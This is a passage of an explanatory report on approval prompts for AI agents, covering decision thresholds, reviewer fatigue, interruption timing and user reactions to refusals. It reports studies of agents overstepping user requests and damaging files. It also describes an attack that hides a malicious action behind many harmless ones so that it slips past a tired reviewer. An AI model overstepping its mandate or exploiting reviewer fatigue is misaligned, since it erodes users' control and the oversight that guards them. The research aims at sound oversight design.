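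People did much better in a smaller study. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, and the 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 60% of those overreaching actions. They saw plain descriptions instead of shell commands, and more than a third of their prompts should have been refused, compared with only one prompt in each of Anthropic's sessions.

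Their decisions also depended on what the agent asked to do. Of those 34 people, 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let it read their bank transactions. Some of these approvals were not mistakes, because a user who knowingly agrees to the phone call has authorised it.

Users often can't tell from a command alone whether to approve it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. For instance, approving "python3 setup.py" permits whatever that script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it.

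### The thresholds with measured figures

The 7.1 seconds that Zou and colleagues measured can replace the invented penalty for asking in the calendar example. Suppose one unit of utility is worth a minute of the user's time. The invented penalty is then 9 seconds, and the measured time is 0.118 units. Yan's participants took a similar time, about 7.9 seconds per prompt.

The table also allows for wrong answers. The calendar rows use the 17.3% error rate from the same group and count every "not sure" as correct. The rows for irreversible actions assume that people approve every action they want and catch either 60% of unwanted ones, as in Yan's study, or 14%, as in Anthropic's.

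| Action and reliability of the answer | Wait below | Ask between | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar, original figures | 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Open the calendar, 7.1 seconds, always right | 0.17 | 0.17 and 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Open the calendar, 7.1 seconds, 17.3% wrong | 0.37 | 0.37 and 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Irreversible action, 7.1 seconds, always right | 0.17 | 0.17 and 0.98 | 0.98 |
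| Irreversible action, user catches 60% | 0.81 | 0.81 and 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Irreversible action, user catches 14% | 0.89 | never | 0.89 |

Using the measured time moves each calendar threshold by only 0.04, while accounting for wrong answers moves them by 0.20 and 0.15. If answering took longer than about 24 seconds, asking about the calendar would not be worthwhile even if every answer were correct.

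If the reviewer catches 14% of unwanted actions, asking is never the best choice, however harmful the action is. At the point where acting and waiting are equally good, the expected harm from acting equals the expected benefit, which is at most 0.7 units. The reviewer prevents 14% of that harm, or less than 0.1 units, which is smaller than the 0.118 units lost by asking. An assistant with such a reviewer should hold back in most of the cases where it would otherwise ask.

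### Why more prompts can catch fewer mistakes

When an approval gate prompts the user more often, most of the extra prompts concern harmless actions. If reading a prompt carefully takes 8 seconds, the user spends under three minutes for each danger found when one prompt in 20 is dangerous. When one in 500 is, the user spends more than an hour and has good reason to stop reading. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses the prompts.

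Requiring approval for more actions can reduce the share of dangerous ones that people stop, because they become less attentive as prompts accumulate. Suppose people catch 17% of the dangerous actions they review in their first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If they review only the riskiest 20 of 100 actions, and those include 90% of the dangerous ones, they stop about 15% of all dangerous actions. If they review all 100, with the dangerous actions spread evenly among the prompts, they stop 11%.

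Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then lost two percentage points of accuracy with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When every action went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best gate sent the reviewer 64% of actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows how the problem could arise but doesn't establish the best setting.

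An attacker could exploit the same weakness. In another simulation, Turan hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The malicious action got past the reviewer 40% of the time when the gate escalated 88% of routine actions, but never when the gate escalated 26%.

Fatigue also makes the approval records that a gate might learn from less reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. A system that treats each approval as evidence of what the user permits would become more confident even if the user had stopped reading the prompts.

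Fewer prompts do not guarantee more attention, though. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the oversteps they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, much as answering questions made people check recommendations less. The groups are not strictly comparable, because Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later and they saw only the actions their rules required them to decide on.

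More checks can make each one easier if they divide up the work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked 48 people to supervise simulated agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Participants either checked the result once at the end or also checked at points chosen to minimise the expected time for reviewing, finding errors and redoing work. The extra checks cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, and each check took 38% less time because there was less to review. The extra checks reduced task time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early but increased it by 4.5% when the agent went wrong late.

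Nearly every task in that study contained an error, so checking carefully was usually worthwhile. This and the high rejection rate for plans are reasons to prefer a few prompts that each cover a meaningful piece of work over a prompt for every command. Users may also change how they supervise as they gain experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

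### When to interrupt

The same question can bother a user more at one moment than at another. Developers need time to rebuild their train of thought after an interruption, and *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) cites research linking this delay to more errors and frustration. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) reports on 15 professional developers who spent five days using an assistant that offered unrequested suggestions. They engaged with 52% of suggestions at natural breaks, such as after saving a finished change to the code's history, and dismissed 62% of those in the middle of a task. These rates are rough because the study included only 229 suggestions.

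Code suggestions offer much more data. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, a team that included Horvitz, derived a threshold from programmers' time. An assistant should hide a suggestion if the probability that the programmer will accept it is below

$$P^*=\frac{\text{time to check it}+\text{delay}}{\text{time to write the code}-\text{time to edit the suggestion}}$$

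If checking and waiting take 5 seconds and an accepted suggestion saves 20, the threshold is 25%.

Mozannar and colleagues trained a model on how 535 Microsoft programmers had responded to about 169,000 GitHub Copilot suggestions. In past sessions, the model could have hidden 25% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected about 95% of those. With random hiding, that figure would have been about 77.5%, the overall rejection rate. Hiding 25% would have removed only about 6% of the suggestions programmers accepted, while hiding 53% would have removed about a fifth.

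The acceptance probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.10, but the times in the formula were harder to estimate. The best model of checking time did little better than always guessing the median. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), an earlier study by the same team, found that programmers sometimes put off thinking about a suggestion, so the time before they accept it can understate the time they spend checking it. Adding 21 programmers' own labels of what they had been doing at each moment raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%. An assistant can't observe most of this activity, but it can look for signs of it. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a system that withholds suggestions while the programmer is typing fast or making many corrections.

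Choosing suggestions by their chance of acceptance can favor short fragments, which programmers accept readily even when a complete answer would save them more time. Mozannar and colleagues ranked partial solutions to 164 programming problems this way. When the prompt included some code, the top choice for more than 60 of the problems was a fragment from the first fifth of the solution.

### How people take a refusal

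In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues studied how users react when an assistant withholds some or all of the requested help. Each of 480 participants rated eight exchanges, giving 3,840 ratings. The requests were worded neutrally, and participants were assigned a harmless or harmful motive to adopt for each one. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for ways to offend a group of people. In each exchange, the assistant refused flatly, refused with a reason, offered a safer topic, gave general information without usable details, or helped in full.

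The motive a participant was playing had almost no direct effect on the ratings, though participants playing malicious users reacted worse to refusals than those playing honest ones. Ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what the participant expected, and also on the manner of refusal. People liked full help best, even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive. Their next preference was partial help, which lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

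If partial help also halved an honest user's real loss and still prevented all the harm, the threshold for holding back full help would be lower. In the phone example, it would fall from a 4.8% probability of theft to 2.4%.

The ratings are weak evidence for the first condition. The participants were role-playing and lost nothing when the assistant refused, while a real owner could lose the only copies of family photographs. The partial answers were also deliberately vague, with no mention that anything was missing, so a real user might rely on one as if it were complete. A developer also cannot assume that the second condition holds. When Uppaal and colleagues tested ambiguous requests, 58% of the replies that stayed general were still unsafe.
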